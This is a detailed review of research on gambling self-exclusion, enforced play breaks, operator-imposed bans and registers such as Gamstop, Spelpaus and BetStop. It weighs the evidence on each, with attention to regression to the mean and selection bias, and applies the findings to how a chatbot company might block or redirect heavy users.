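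Newer trials also test soft measures. *Promoting safer gambling through social norms and goal setting* (2024) reports that participants in a small randomised trial found messages of this kind acceptable, but the trial was meant to show whether a larger one would be practical. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) designed a randomised experiment to test whether opting out of gambling companies' emails and texts reduces betting and harm. No larger trial of a lockout lasting days appears to have followed the French one.

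### Enforced breaks

An enforced break is a lockout lasting minutes. It could give gamblers time to think, but it could also make them more eager to continue. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) found evidence that breaks increase eagerness. In the study, 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then had no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Craving was lowest with no break and highest after the eight-minute break. One explanation is that interrupting a habit creates an unpleasant tension, which people can relieve by finishing what they were doing.

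The students were not playing for real money, and few people become absorbed in gambling within 15 minutes. Another laboratory experiment, *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, found that three-minute breaks slowed people's betting during a losing run but did not change how long they kept playing.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, tested breaks on 21,129 customers of Norsk Tipping. The company already imposed a 90-second break on anyone who had played online for an hour without a pause. The researchers randomly assigned some players to breaks of five or 15 minutes instead. According to the *Research review* from IAGR, an association of gambling regulators, the company wanted the most protective break that would not drive players to operators with weaker safeguards.

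The table covers the groups whose break message included a logout button but no spending figures. The extra wait is the time between the end of the break and the player's next bet.

| Enforced break | Median extra wait | A quarter waited at least | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes | −17% |

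The 15-minute break kept people away for longer than the break itself, but after half of these breaks the player was betting again within seven minutes of being allowed to. In every group, people bet less in the hour after they returned than in the hour before the break, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly with the length of the break. The experiment cannot show how much of the fall the breaks caused, because every player had some kind of break and an hour of unusually heavy play tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

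These results make it less likely that longer breaks lead to heavier betting, but they don't rule out craving, because the researchers did not ask players how they felt. An earlier study of Norwegian gambling machines found higher spending in the 24 hours after a 90-second break. But *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* points out that this earlier study compared people who had played for an hour with people who had stopped just short of one, so the first group may have been keener gamblers.

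Adding a logout button lengthened the wait by about 24%, while adding each player's losses for the day to the break message did not lengthen it. This suggests that making it easy to leave may work better than giving people more information.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) found in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* that once the experiment ended and everyone was back on 90-second breaks, only a fraction of the longer waits remained, mainly among people who had been through many long breaks. ChatGPT's optional break reminder is milder than any of these measures.

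A much longer break may be more effective. Riley and colleagues describe a European operator that imposed a 60-minute break on British customers who had deposited money ten times within 24 hours. The share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45% on the day of a break. But the operator applied the rule automatically, not at random, and some people who had made ten deposits may have had no money left to bet.

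### A tutorial before returning

A company can also intervene when an excluded customer returns. In Ontario, people who have excluded themselves from casinos must apply to return, and in 2016 the province began requiring them to complete an online tutorial first. It took 20 to 30 minutes and covered how games work, how to stay in control and where to find help. *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* (Turner, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared 131 people who applied in the year before the change with 104 who applied in the year after it.

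The tutorial had no significant effect on gambling, gambling problems, knowledge or help-seeking. One likely reason is that people already knew most of what it taught, since both groups answered more than 80% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start.

The study was not randomised, so any other change between the two years could have hidden or imitated an effect. About half the participants also dropped out of each follow-up survey. At six months, 72% of the tutorial group and 60% of the others had lower problem scores than before exclusion, but the researchers calculated that they would have needed 543 people to confirm a difference that large. By 12 months, the difference had disappeared.

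In both groups combined, the share with severe problems fell from 66% before exclusion to 39% a year after returning. Turner and colleagues credit exclusion, but everyone in the study had excluded themselves, so there was nobody to compare them with. People tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, and some would have improved anyway.

### A short block compared with contact from a person

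No trial has randomly assigned similar gamblers to either a block or a phone call. The French trial gave a week's block to 30 people with moderate problems, and the Norwegian one assigned calls to 1,003 people with very heavy losses. A call could look better than a block because people with heavy losses have more to cut, or because a large trial can detect effects that a small one misses.

The evidence for contacting gamblers is nevertheless much stronger than the evidence for short blocks. Among the people it reached, the Norwegian call reduced theoretical losses by about a quarter relative to the control group, and the effect lasted a year. No short block has shown a similar effect, although the French trial was too small to rule one out. This is a reason to take good redirection seriously as an alternative to ending a conversation.

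The contact may not have to come from a person. The Norwegian letter also helped, and for people who mainly played the lottery it did about as well as the call. Yakovenko and Hodgins ran a randomised trial with 201 gamblers who had excluded themselves (*Effectiveness of a voluntary casino self-exclusion online self-management program*). According to Riley and colleagues, online and in-person support did equally well, although nobody in either group stayed away from gambling for the whole exclusion.

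The Norwegian and Swedish callers also offered to help customers set limits or take a break, so a call can lead to a block that the person has chosen. A member of staff might tell Nadia that she had spent 40 hours with the chatbot that week and offer to close it at midnight. But the call would reveal that someone at the company had looked at her account, which could frighten her, since she already sees hidden messages in number plates. More than a third of the people Norsk Tipping tried to phone did not answer, and she might not either.

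## What gambling account records show after an exclusion ends

The French trial blocked people for a week, but many gamblers shut themselves out for months or years. Researchers do not appear to have randomly assigned anyone a block that long, so much of the evidence comes from gambling companies' account records. These show exactly what each customer bet with the company. But customers chose whether to exclude themselves and for how long, so any difference in their later gambling may reflect who made those choices rather than the effect of the exclusion.

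### Who came back to a British casino site

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling Among a Real-World Sample*, studied 3,203 customers of one British online casino who excluded themselves between January 2021 and August 2022. They tried to match each customer with a control of the same gender and age group who had played the same types of game, gambled on a similar number of days and bet within 10% of the same amount over the previous month. The last two rows of the table cover only the customers who had a match.

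| | Up to 38 days | 90 days to a year |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,820 | 1,383 |
| Average length of block | 27 days | 230 days |
| Came back to the site | 75.3% | 0.9% |
| Came back, matched players only | 74.6% | 0.8% |
| Controls who gambled in the later period | 76.8% | 47.9% |

Half of the players who came back did so within a week of the block ending. After a short block, returning players bet about as much as their matched controls; 52.1% bet more than their control, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study's regression implies that the typical amount bet fell by about 40% among returning players and 45% among controls. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the block's true effect could be anything from a 20% reduction in betting to a 50% increase.

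The 75.3% should be compared with the figure for the controls, who had not been blocked. Almost a quarter of those matched to short-term excluders were not gambling on the site in the later period either. A short block therefore seems to have made little difference to whether people remained customers.

### Whether longer blocks work better

Only 12 of the 1,383 people who chose a long block came back. They differed from the people with short blocks in more than the length of the block, so the low return rate is not enough to show that a chatbot company should lock people out for months instead of days.

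People chose how long to block themselves, so someone who wants a rest before the next payday will pick a month, and someone who has decided to give up gambling will pick a year. The people who chose long blocks had already bet about a quarter less in the month before the block, and more than half of their controls stopped gambling on the site without any block.

Some people who choose a long exclusion have barely started gambling. In *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) found that half of the 7,732 customers they studied who chose a six-month exclusion from the betting company Unibet had registered less than seven days earlier. Many of them might never have become regular customers. Hopfgartner and colleagues avoided the most extreme cases by leaving out anyone who excluded themselves within 30 days of registering.

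The two groups probably also faced different rules for coming back, which the study does not mention. *Remote time-out facility*, a rule from Britain's Gambling Commission, requires operators to offer breaks of up to six weeks. The Commission's separate code for longer blocks, *Self-exclusion*, sets a minimum of six months. When that period ends, the exclusion continues for at least seven more years unless the customer asks to gamble again. They must ask by phone or in person, then wait a day.

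An operator can depart from the code if it can justify an alternative, and it is unclear which procedure applied to 90-day blocks. But most people who chose a long block probably had to phone before they could return, and someone who did nothing stayed shut out. The national register works similarly. According to Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*, a person has to request a code from their account and then phone the scheme.

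Another Gambling Commission rule requires operators to close a self-excluded customer's account and return the money in it. If someone later opened a new account, the anonymised records might have listed them as a new player, and the study would have missed their return.

French gamblers face none of these obstacles. The site emails customers when the exclusion ends, and they can play again straight away (Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues, *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers*, 2019). In an earlier study by Luquiens and others, reported by Riley and colleagues, more than two-thirds of online poker players returned after their first self-exclusion. The contrast suggests that the steps needed to return matter as well as the length of the exclusion, although poker players may differ from casino players, and the French researchers followed their players for much longer.

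The British follow-up was also short for people with long blocks. Everyone had at least 30 days to return, but someone who began a one-year exclusion in June 2021 had only about two months to do so before the records stopped. The median return came after seven days in both groups, so Hopfgartner and colleagues thought the short follow-up might matter little. But the median for long blocks comes from only 12 people and leaves out anyone who returned after the records stopped.

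The researchers found a match for only 44% of the self-excluders. This is less of a problem for the return rates, which cover everyone and were nearly the same among matched players. It matters more for the finding about betting, which comes from roughly 470 pairs in which both people gambled afterwards. That finding may not apply to people with unusual habits, because they are hard to match. Too few people returned from long blocks for the researchers to tell whether a long block changes how much people bet.

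The difference in return rates is so large that selection probably does not explain all of it. An operator could measure the effect of length by randomly varying the length it suggests while keeping the return procedure the same, and then vary the procedure separately. Owen's lockout ends automatically on Thursday. Requiring him to ask for access might do more than adding a week, but the same requirement would keep out people who need the service and find it hard to ask.

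The study also has no data on exclusions longer than a year. Gamstop (2026) reported that more than half of the 614,738 people on Britain's national register in mid-2026 had chosen the five-year maximum. That share overstates how often people choose five years, because longer exclusions stay on the register for longer.

### Losses that would have fallen anyway

Luquiens and colleagues studied everyone who excluded themselves for the first time from Winamax, a French poker site, between June 2010 and October 2016. They compared these 4,887 people with 4,451 controls of the same gender and age who had held their accounts for about as long. The table shows averages over four weeks. The money figures are players' losses minus their winnings.

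| | Before exclusion | 12 months after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost by self-excluders | €398.50 | €32.30 |
| Money lost by controls | €12.90 | €4.20 |
| Time played by self-excluders | 32.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Time played by controls | 3.5 hours | 1.3 hours |

Self-excluders' losses fell by €366, or 92%, and the researchers found that exclusion had a highly significant effect, but much of that fall might have happened without exclusion.

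Losses vary from month to month, and people are more likely to exclude themselves after a particularly bad month. A more ordinary month usually follows whether or not they exclude themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the self-excluders normally lost €100 every four weeks. Returning to normal would take their losses from €398 to €100, which accounts for €298 of the €366 drop. The remaining €68 could be due to the exclusion or to the resolve that led people to sign up for it.

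Luck makes the problem worse, because a poker player who has terrible cards for a month can lose far more than usual without playing any more. Hours played depend less on luck, so they are a better guide here. They fell by 81% among self-excluders and 63% among controls.

A good control group would have had an equally bad month. For technical reasons, the researchers could not match people on money or time, and the controls had lost only €13 on average. They had no bad month to recover from, so their average loss could hardly have fallen by €366. The main statistical test compared how the two groups changed over time, and such different starting points made a difference almost certain. Records of each excluded person's losses over the year before exclusion would have shown whether losing €398 was normal for them.

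The passage of time may account for some of the fall. The average exclusion lasted 614 days, so the final check came about two years and eight months after people signed up for exclusion. Many players would have lost interest in a poker site by then anyway.

To make the groups more alike, Luquiens and colleagues compared only people who had lost more than €170 in the four weeks before. That included almost half of the self-excluders but only 79 controls. The effect on money was no longer statistically significant. The groups' changes differed by 0.18 of a standard deviation (d = 0.18), which is a small effect, and with so few controls the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The controls' losses also fell, though they had never excluded themselves. The researchers took this to suggest that many heavy gamblers recover on their own, but regression to the mean would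 produce the same pattern, because the comparison included only people who had just lost a lot of money.

Among those who had played for more than 23 hours, exclusion did have a significant effect on time (d = 0.34). Exclusion may therefore have reduced how long these players spent playing, but its effect on the heaviest losses is uncertain. Exclusions of less than 90 days had no significant effect on either group, but those comparisons had only 18 controls for money and 35 for time.

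This problem was smaller in the British study because its controls had bet similar amounts. The controls' typical betting still fell by about 45%, so a simple before-and-after comparison can be very misleading. A chatbot company would have the same difficulty if it locked Owen out after his three worst nights, because he would probably make fewer threats the next month even if the lockout had no effect.

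### Gambling at other companies

In one company's records, a customer who has moved to a competitor looks the same as one who has stopped gambling. The 99% who did not return to the British casino after a long block could include many people who gambled on other sites, licensed or not.

Luquiens and colleagues pointed out that they measured gambling after the exclusion had ended, when people could use the original site again. That helps a little, but someone who had spent a year and a half gambling elsewhere might have had no reason to go back.

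Bank records can fill part of this gap because they include payments to different gambling companies. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2022 transactions of about a million British users of a credit-scoring service. About 650,000 of them gambled, and the median gambler paid two gambling businesses, so one operator's records would miss some of the gambling of at least half of them. *Scaling Up the Evidence* (Murphy and Muggleton, 2025) argued that bank data give a more complete and objective view than surveys or operators' records.

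Researchers have used bank data to study milder tools than self-exclusion. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Patterns of play* (2021) compared Monzo bank customers' spending in the week before and the week after they first switched on a block on gambling payments. It also compared their cash withdrawals, which could show whether they were taking out money to bet in shops. But people may switch on a block after an unusually expensive week, so their spending might have fallen the next week even without the block (regression to the mean).

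A randomised trial avoids that weakness. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a trial of 9,701 customers of a bank who had each put £150 or more into gambling over 30 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to get no message or one of two messages promoting the bank's spending limits and payment blocks, then tracked their gambling spending for 11 weeks. The trial tests the messages, so it cannot show what happens to people who exclude themselves.

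No published study appears to have used bank data to follow self-excluders. Such a study would need the date each person's exclusion began and several months of data from before it, so that one bad month did not distort the comparison. It would still miss cash bets and payments from accounts at other banks.

### Accounts closed by the company

Unlike self-excluders, Owen did not ask to be blocked. Some of Britain's largest gambling companies share a scheme called GamProtect, which an operator uses after closing the account of a customer who has disclosed a serious problem, such as a gambling addiction. According to Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026), the operator shares the customer's name, date of birth and contact details so that other members can find and close that person's accounts too. Members can keep matching the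 person for an initial five years, and sometimes for as long as 35.

Miller (2024) reported in *GamProtect Launch Event* that the scheme had identified 5,527 people. At least one operator had matched 88% of them, and at least two had matched 66%. If these were matches at other operators, as Payment Expert describes them, closing only the first account would have left most of these people with another account. They are not typical customers, since people with serious gambling problems are likely to hold several accounts. A match also does not show that the person would have used the other account.

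In *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom of information request, the Gambling Commission reported that 12,778 people had been registered with the scheme by 20 March 2026. It held no figures on how often the scheme had stopped someone from gambling or opening an account, and it would not confirm or deny whether it held any on people who gambled despite being registered. The published figures therefore show how many people operators tried to shut out, but not what happened to them.

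Operators also restrict customers for business reasons. SoloAzar's *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* reported that companies had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million active accounts, about fifty times the number of people on GamProtect. A count of restricted accounts that did not separate the reasons would be a poor measure of protection. Anthropic's total of banned accounts has the same limitation.

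German law requires operators to exclude customers who appear to be at risk of addiction or betting more than they can afford. In *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*, Meyer (2025) found that operators and relatives together accounted for only 9,832 of 303,876 exclusions on the national register in 2024, or 3.2%. The share was 11.1% at casinos but 0.7% at slot-machine halls. Meyer suggested that operators are reluctant to exclude people who bring in much of their revenue, but could not test this explanation with the data, which do not include reasons for individual exclusions.

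The evidence on what happens after imposed exclusions comes from surveys, not account records. Riley and colleagues describe a study of people excluded from casinos, which found that those who chose exclusion and those who had it imposed on them showed similar reductions in gambling eight years later. This is mildly encouraging for bans, because it suggests that people can cut back without having asked for help. But comparing the two groups can't show how much either would have improved without being excluded.

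*Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* surveyed 242 gamblers three times in Switzerland, where one exclusion applies to every casino. Between the first and last survey, reported casino visits fell by 96% among the 33 people excluded throughout, 24% among those excluded for only part of the study, and 23% among those never excluded. The 33 were still excluded at the end, so their result shows that the block kept most of them out of Swiss casinos, but not what they would do once it was lifted.

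## Surveys of excluded gamblers on breaches, unlicensed sites and trust

Surveys can fill some of the gaps in gambling companies' records, because researchers can ask people about all their gambling and whether they still value being excluded. But published figures on gambling despite exclusion range from 8% to 68%, largely because researchers asked different people and counted different things.

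| People asked | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 135 self-excluders in a Swedish survey of past-year gamblers, 2022 | Any gambling during exclusion | 49% |
| 65 self-excluders in a Swedish survey of frequent online gamblers, 2020 | Any gambling during exclusion | 38% |
| 60 self-excluded patients at a Swedish clinic, 2021 | Any gambling during exclusion | 68% |
| 4,651 users of Gamstop, Britain's online register, 2024 | Use of unlicensed or illegal sites | 8% |
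| 100 British black-market users with experience of gambling addiction | Using the black market to get round Gamstop | 67% |

### Who is missing from the Swedish surveys

Sweden's national register, Spelpaus, opened in 2019 and lets people shut themselves out of all licensed gambling for one, three, six or 12 months. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a May 2022 survey of 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of these, 135 had used Spelpaus. Of the 133 who said whether they had gambled while excluded, 65 said they had.

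The survey included only people who had gambled in the past year, so it left out those for whom exclusion had worked best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people exclude themselves. Of these, 300 gamble during the exclusion, 350 wait until it ends and then start again, and 350 give up gambling for good. A survey of past-year gamblers would miss the people who gave up, so it would put the breach rate at 46% (300 of 650) when the true rate was 30%.

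The 49% also includes gambling that Spelpaus was never meant to stop. The register does not cover lottery tickets sold in shops or the small-stakes casino tables in some Swedish restaurants, yet 21 people mentioned lotteries and 12 mentioned restaurant casinos. The figure therefore counts buying a lottery ticket in a supermarket the same as losing heavily at an offshore casino.

Online casino games are a better test, because Spelpaus covers every licensed site. Forty people said they had played these games while excluded, or 30% of those who answered the question about breaches. The true share in this sample may be higher, because the published percentages imply that only about 49 of the 65 people who breached said what they had played.

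Two years earlier, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, found a breach rate of 38%, or 25 of 65 self-excluders. The rise to 49% is weak evidence that people were learning to get round the register, because with so few people in each survey, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if nothing had changed. The 2020 survey also included only people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year, and it took place when the register was 17 months old. By 2022, people had had two more years in which to breach their exclusion at least once.

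*Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (Tjernberg, Helgesson et al., 2025) cites a survey by Sweden's gambling regulator in which 25% said they had used unlicensed operators while excluded. The paper also describes the 38% and 49% as use of unlicensed operators, but those figures include lottery tickets and other legal gambling, so 25% is the better comparison for displacement to unlicensed sites.

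In the 2022 survey, 89% of the people who breached their exclusion had at least moderate gambling problems, compared with 69% of those who did not. Exclusion may be least likely to stop the people who need it most. However, the researchers measured these problems after the exclusion had begun, so breaching it may have made some people's problems worse.

### Patients in treatment

*Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) reviewed the records of people who sought treatment at a specialist clinic in southern Sweden between January and September 2021. Sixty of the 74 patients with usable records had excluded themselves, and 41 of the 60 had gambled anyway, mostly on unlicensed websites.

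A person who signs up to Spelpaus and stops gambling has little reason to visit a gambling clinic. The 68% therefore describes people who still needed help after excluding themselves, and it would badly overstate the failure rate among everyone on the register. The figure is more useful to therapists, who should not assume that an excluded patient has stopped gambling.

Gaps in the records make the clinic's rate less certain. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) covered new patients at the same clinic from 2019 to August 2021. Of 114 self-excluders, 67 had gambled during the exclusion, 38 denied it, and the notes did not record whether the other nine had. The rate is 59% if none of the nine had gambled and 67% if all of them had. The notes also did not distinguish a single evening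 of gambling from a relapse lasting months.

Results from older schemes that covered only physical venues varied just as widely. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review by Kotter and colleagues in which between 8% and 55% of people excluded from casinos had returned to those casinos during the exclusion, and between 12% and 75% had gambled somewhere else. Operators need to measure these two outcomes separately rather than as a single "breach rate", because better checks at the door can reduce returns but don't stop people from gambling elsewhere.

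### The two British figures

Gamstop's 8% comes from a survey that the research company Ipsos sent to 175,000 Gamstop users in 2024. Gamstop Group's annual review for that year reports that 4,651 people answered. Unlike the Swedish surveys, this one could reach people who had given up gambling, and the 8% counts only unlicensed or illegal operators. Both differences would make the 8% lower than the Swedish figures even if people in the two countries behaved the same way.

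The 8% is still probably too low. Fewer than 3% of the people invited took part, and those who had got round the block may have been less willing to answer a survey about it. If they were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 15%. If they were a third as likely, it would be about 21%.

Some people may also have used unlicensed sites without knowing it. In the same survey, 75% said they no longer gambled online. Up to a quarter therefore still did, which is about three times the share who reported using unlicensed operators. Part of that gap could come from people whose exclusions had already ended.

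The 67% comes from a Deal Me Out survey of 100 people who had used the black market and had experience of gambling addiction. Two-thirds said they used it to get round Gamstop. In an update for gambling operators, Gamstop (2025) compared this result with its own figure of 8% and called for "robust data, based on a substantial sample size".

These two figures measure different things, so a larger sample behind one doesn't make the other wrong. Ipsos asked Gamstop users whether they had used the black market, while Deal Me Out asked black-market users whether they were avoiding Gamstop. Gamstop had about 508,000 active exclusions in mid-2025, and 8% of that is roughly 40,000 people. If all 40,000 had experienced addiction and made up 67% of the black market's addicted users, there would be about 60,000 such users in total. Both percentages could therefore be correct.

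The 67% and 8% figures are not interchangeable. If the 8% is right, quoting the 67% as the share of excluded gamblers who end up on illegal sites would exaggerate the problem about eightfold. Gamstop also can't use the 8% to show that few black-market customers are people it was supposed to protect. Britain's Gambling Commission treats self-excluders as one of four main audiences for illegal sites.

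### What excluded gamblers did in Switzerland

A breach rate doesn't distinguish people who gambled once from those who gamble every night. The Swiss survey, *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, is more informative because the researchers asked how often people played each type of game and repeated the questions six and 12 months later. A Swiss exclusion covers casinos, licensed online games, online lotteries and online sports betting, but not lotteries and betting offered in shops and similar places.

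The table compares the 33 people who remained excluded throughout with the 133 who were never excluded. It gives the average number of times they played per month. The last row totals all types of gambling, including small ones not listed.

| Type of gambling | Excluded, first survey | Excluded, a year later | Never excluded, first survey | Never excluded, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casinos | 6.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
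| Licensed online games | 9.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Online lotteries and sports betting | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lotteries and betting offline | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Foreign online games | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| All gambling | 33.9 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 10.8 |

Excluded people almost stopped using casinos and licensed online games, and they did not make up for it by gambling elsewhere. They also gambled less on foreign sites, and the share who used them fell from 55% to 30%. Overall, they gambled about two-thirds less often, compared with a fifth less often among people who were never excluded.

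Only four of the 33 (12.1%) stopped gambling completely. Judging the scheme by abstinence alone would make it a failure for the other 29, although as a group they were gambling far less. The same caution applies to the earlier comparison between ending a conversation and redirecting it, which included the share of people who carry on elsewhere. If many of them carry on much less often than before, counting everyone who carries on at all would make ending look worse than it is.

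The survey does not rule out displacement. Play on foreign sites fell by 46% among excluded people but by 65% among those who were never excluded. If the excluded group's play had also fallen by 65%, they would have used foreign sites about twice a month at the end instead of three times. The extra session each month could be displacement or chance, and with 33 people the researchers could not tell which. Nine excluded people still spent at least 1,000 francs a month at the end, down from 19 at the start, and another seven did not answer the question.

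Exclusion probably doesn't explain all of the improvement either. The excluded group gambled much more heavily at the start, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. Casinos also closed twice during the study because of the pandemic. The researchers asked people to leave those periods out of their answers, but a long closure could have changed people's habits in ways that lasted after casinos reopened.

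Gambling problems followed a similar course. On a questionnaire where a score of 5 or more indicates probable pathological gambling, the excluded group's average fell from 5.0 to 2.8 over the year, while the average for people who were never excluded stayed at 1.3. The researchers recommended raising the minimum exclusion from three months to six, arguing that the crucial improvement came in the second half of the year. The median did fall from 4 to 1 in those six months, but the average fell more in the first half (1.4 points) than in the second (0.8), so the scores only weakly support a six-month minimum.

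### Imposed and chosen exclusion

Swiss casinos must exclude a customer when they have proof or a strong suspicion that the person has excessive debts or is betting more than they can afford. Of the 87 excluded people who answered the first survey, 17 had not asked to be excluded. This was more common online (12 of 40) than in casinos (five of 47).

Seventeen people are too few for a useful comparison of what happened next, so the researchers turned to earlier casino studies, which found no significant difference in how imposed and chosen exclusion affected gambling. One of them, by Kotter and colleagues, found that 20.5% of excluded people had stopped gambling entirely, a higher share than in the Swiss survey.

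A person who can't get into the casino gambles less there whether or not they agreed to stay out, and the interruption may be enough to break a habit. But in Switzerland, a person whose exclusion was imposed must complete an assessment with a treatment provider and show that they can afford to gamble before it is lifted. A casino employee then usually follows up for two months. After a ban, Owen would get an appeal form and no such contact, so he might do worse than the Swiss gamblers.

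The line between chosen and imposed exclusion is also not always clear. Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed 15 Spelpaus users. One had failed to get his debts settled because he had not excluded himself for a full year, and he was thinking of signing up for 12 months so that he could apply again. Others had decided together with their families, or had signed up to stop a relative from gambling in their name. These exclusions all count as voluntary, though some of these people may have had little wish to stop. In surveys that compare people who chose exclusion with people who were forced out, the two groups may therefore overlap, which would make any difference between them harder to find.

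### Whether people still trust the schemes

Gamstop (2024) reported that 74% of respondents in the Ipsos survey were satisfied with Gamstop and 80% would recommend it. Of the respondents, 78% said it had delivered the results they hoped for and 72% felt safer after registering. In an earlier evaluation of Gamstop, 82% of users said they had stopped gambling or cut down.

Gamstop chose and commissioned Ipsos itself, according to Gamstop Group's *Gamstop annual report 2023*. Gambling operators fund Gamstop through annual licence fees, and both Gamstop and the operators benefit from a finding that the scheme works, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people with strong feelings about Gamstop, good or bad, were probably more likely to reply.

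Even so, more than a quarter of respondents said gambling was still having a very negative effect on their finances, their mental health or both. According to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*, Ipsos concluded the benefits were greatest for people "seeking a lifestyle change rather than a break". That fits the account records, in which few people who had chosen a long block came back. It also suggests that Gamstop works best for people who had already decided to stop, so its users' satisfaction is a poor guide to how people would feel about a block they never wanted.

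The Swedish interviews give a better idea of what people value. Several people said they were relieved that they no longer had to decide. One man said that once he had excluded himself there was nothing he could do about it, so he could relax and stop thinking about gambling. Others said they got along better with their families, and a few said they gambled more moderately after the exclusion ended.

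Six of the 15 had gambled on overseas sites while excluded. One woman said that Spelpaus gave "a little bit of a false sense of security", because it did nothing for people who moved to other sites. She and others still wanted it expanded, including to sites in other countries, rather than abolished. Eleven of the 15 had used Spelpaus at least twice, which suggests that people can still trust a block after it has failed them.

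They complained mainly that the rules made the return to gambling too sudden. Some had waited for the exclusion to end so that they could gamble straight away, and one man said he started receiving advertising again as soon as his ended. They suggested a notice period of one to three months, a deposit limit for people coming back, or a phone call before they return. The researchers recruited the 15 participants through social media advertisements, so the interviews can show which complaints exist but not how common they are. People who had found Spelpaus useless may also have been less willing to be interviewed about it for an hour.

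A block offered by a chatbot company would carry the same risk of false security. If Nadia asked one chatbot to shut her out after midnight, her sister might stop checking on her, even though Nadia could still open a different chatbot. The company could reduce that risk by telling Nadia plainly what the block does not cover.

### Exclusion combined with software and counselling

TalkBanStop, a British partnership, tries to close some of these gaps by combining three services. GamCare runs a helpline, Gamstop keeps people out of licensed sites, and Gamban supplies software that blocks gambling sites and apps from around the world on a person's devices. The software can stop some excluded gamblers from moving to unlicensed sites, which a national register can't do.

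GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a one-hour online session with 55 people who had used at least one of the services. Of these, 68% said using more than one had made it much easier to cut down, and another 20% said a bit easier. Just over half strongly agreed that combining tools with support had changed their behaviour. Participants said the combination could make gambling "impossible", or at least inconvenient enough to stop them acting on impulse.

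These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small and favourable group. The evaluation was for the partnership's own use, and GamCare and Gamban supplied all the participants from a survey of people with a free Gamban licence. People who had given up on the software, or had never started using it, were unlikely to be included. There was also no comparison group, so participants had to imagine how they would have managed with only one service. A trial could provide better evidence by randomly offering some new Gamstop users immediate help to install the software, then comparing their gambling a few months later with that of people who had received only a link.

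The evaluation is more convincing on where people drop out. Among participants, 47% described the step from the helpline to Gamstop as very smooth, but only 33% said the same of the step from the helpline to Gamban, and 26% of the step from Gamstop to treatment. In the partnership's own records for 2023–24, 71% of the software links that helpline advisers sent led to a sign-up. This high rate again favours help from a person, though callers who ask for a link are already motivated.

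Some participants still found ways round the software, and others had trouble using it on their devices. Few seem to have thought of the three services as one scheme. One participant knew all three by name but said, "I don't know what TalkBanStop is."

### Closing gaps and cancelling early

Australia's register, BetStop, opened in August 2023 and covers licensed online and phone betting. People can exclude themselves for three months to life. The law required a review after the first year, and the government appointed Richard Eccles to lead it. In *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, Eccles (2025) judged the scheme a success, based mainly on meetings with and submissions from users, counsellors, regulators and betting companies.

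The review heard that some people could still bet because the details they had given BetStop did not match those on their betting accounts. Eccles found that the extent of the problem was unclear and that it rarely came up in complaints. However, complaints are a weak measure because someone who has deliberately got round the block is unlikely to report it.

Asking for more personal details at registration would catch more mismatches but slow down sign-up. Many people register in a crisis, and users told the review that they valued the quick process. If stricter checks kept out a few more determined gamblers but caused many others to abandon the form, the register could protect fewer people. Eccles therefore recommended that the regulator, the register's operator and industry experts work together to improve matching, and aim in the longer term for BetStop and betting companies to collect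 the same details.

BetStop also lets users name a support person, whom it contacts at important moments, such as when an exclusion is about to end. Only about one in ten active users has named one. Those who have are more likely to have chosen a lifetime exclusion (70% compared with 56%), and people who cancelled early were less likely to have had a support person. Eccles recommended that BetStop encourage more people to name one. Doing so may help, but people willing to tell a friend about their gambling were probably more committed from the start, so the figures don't show that naming someone prevents cancellation.

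By 1 December 2025, 53,308 people had registered with BetStop and 34,266 registrations were active. The difference of about 19,000 includes exclusions that had expired, so it is not a count of people who gave up on self-exclusion. It also leaves out people who stayed on the register while betting elsewhere. BetStop does not cover betting in person, and Eccles recommended extending it to online keno, a fast lottery game on which some sites let customers spend up to $1,000 every three minutes.

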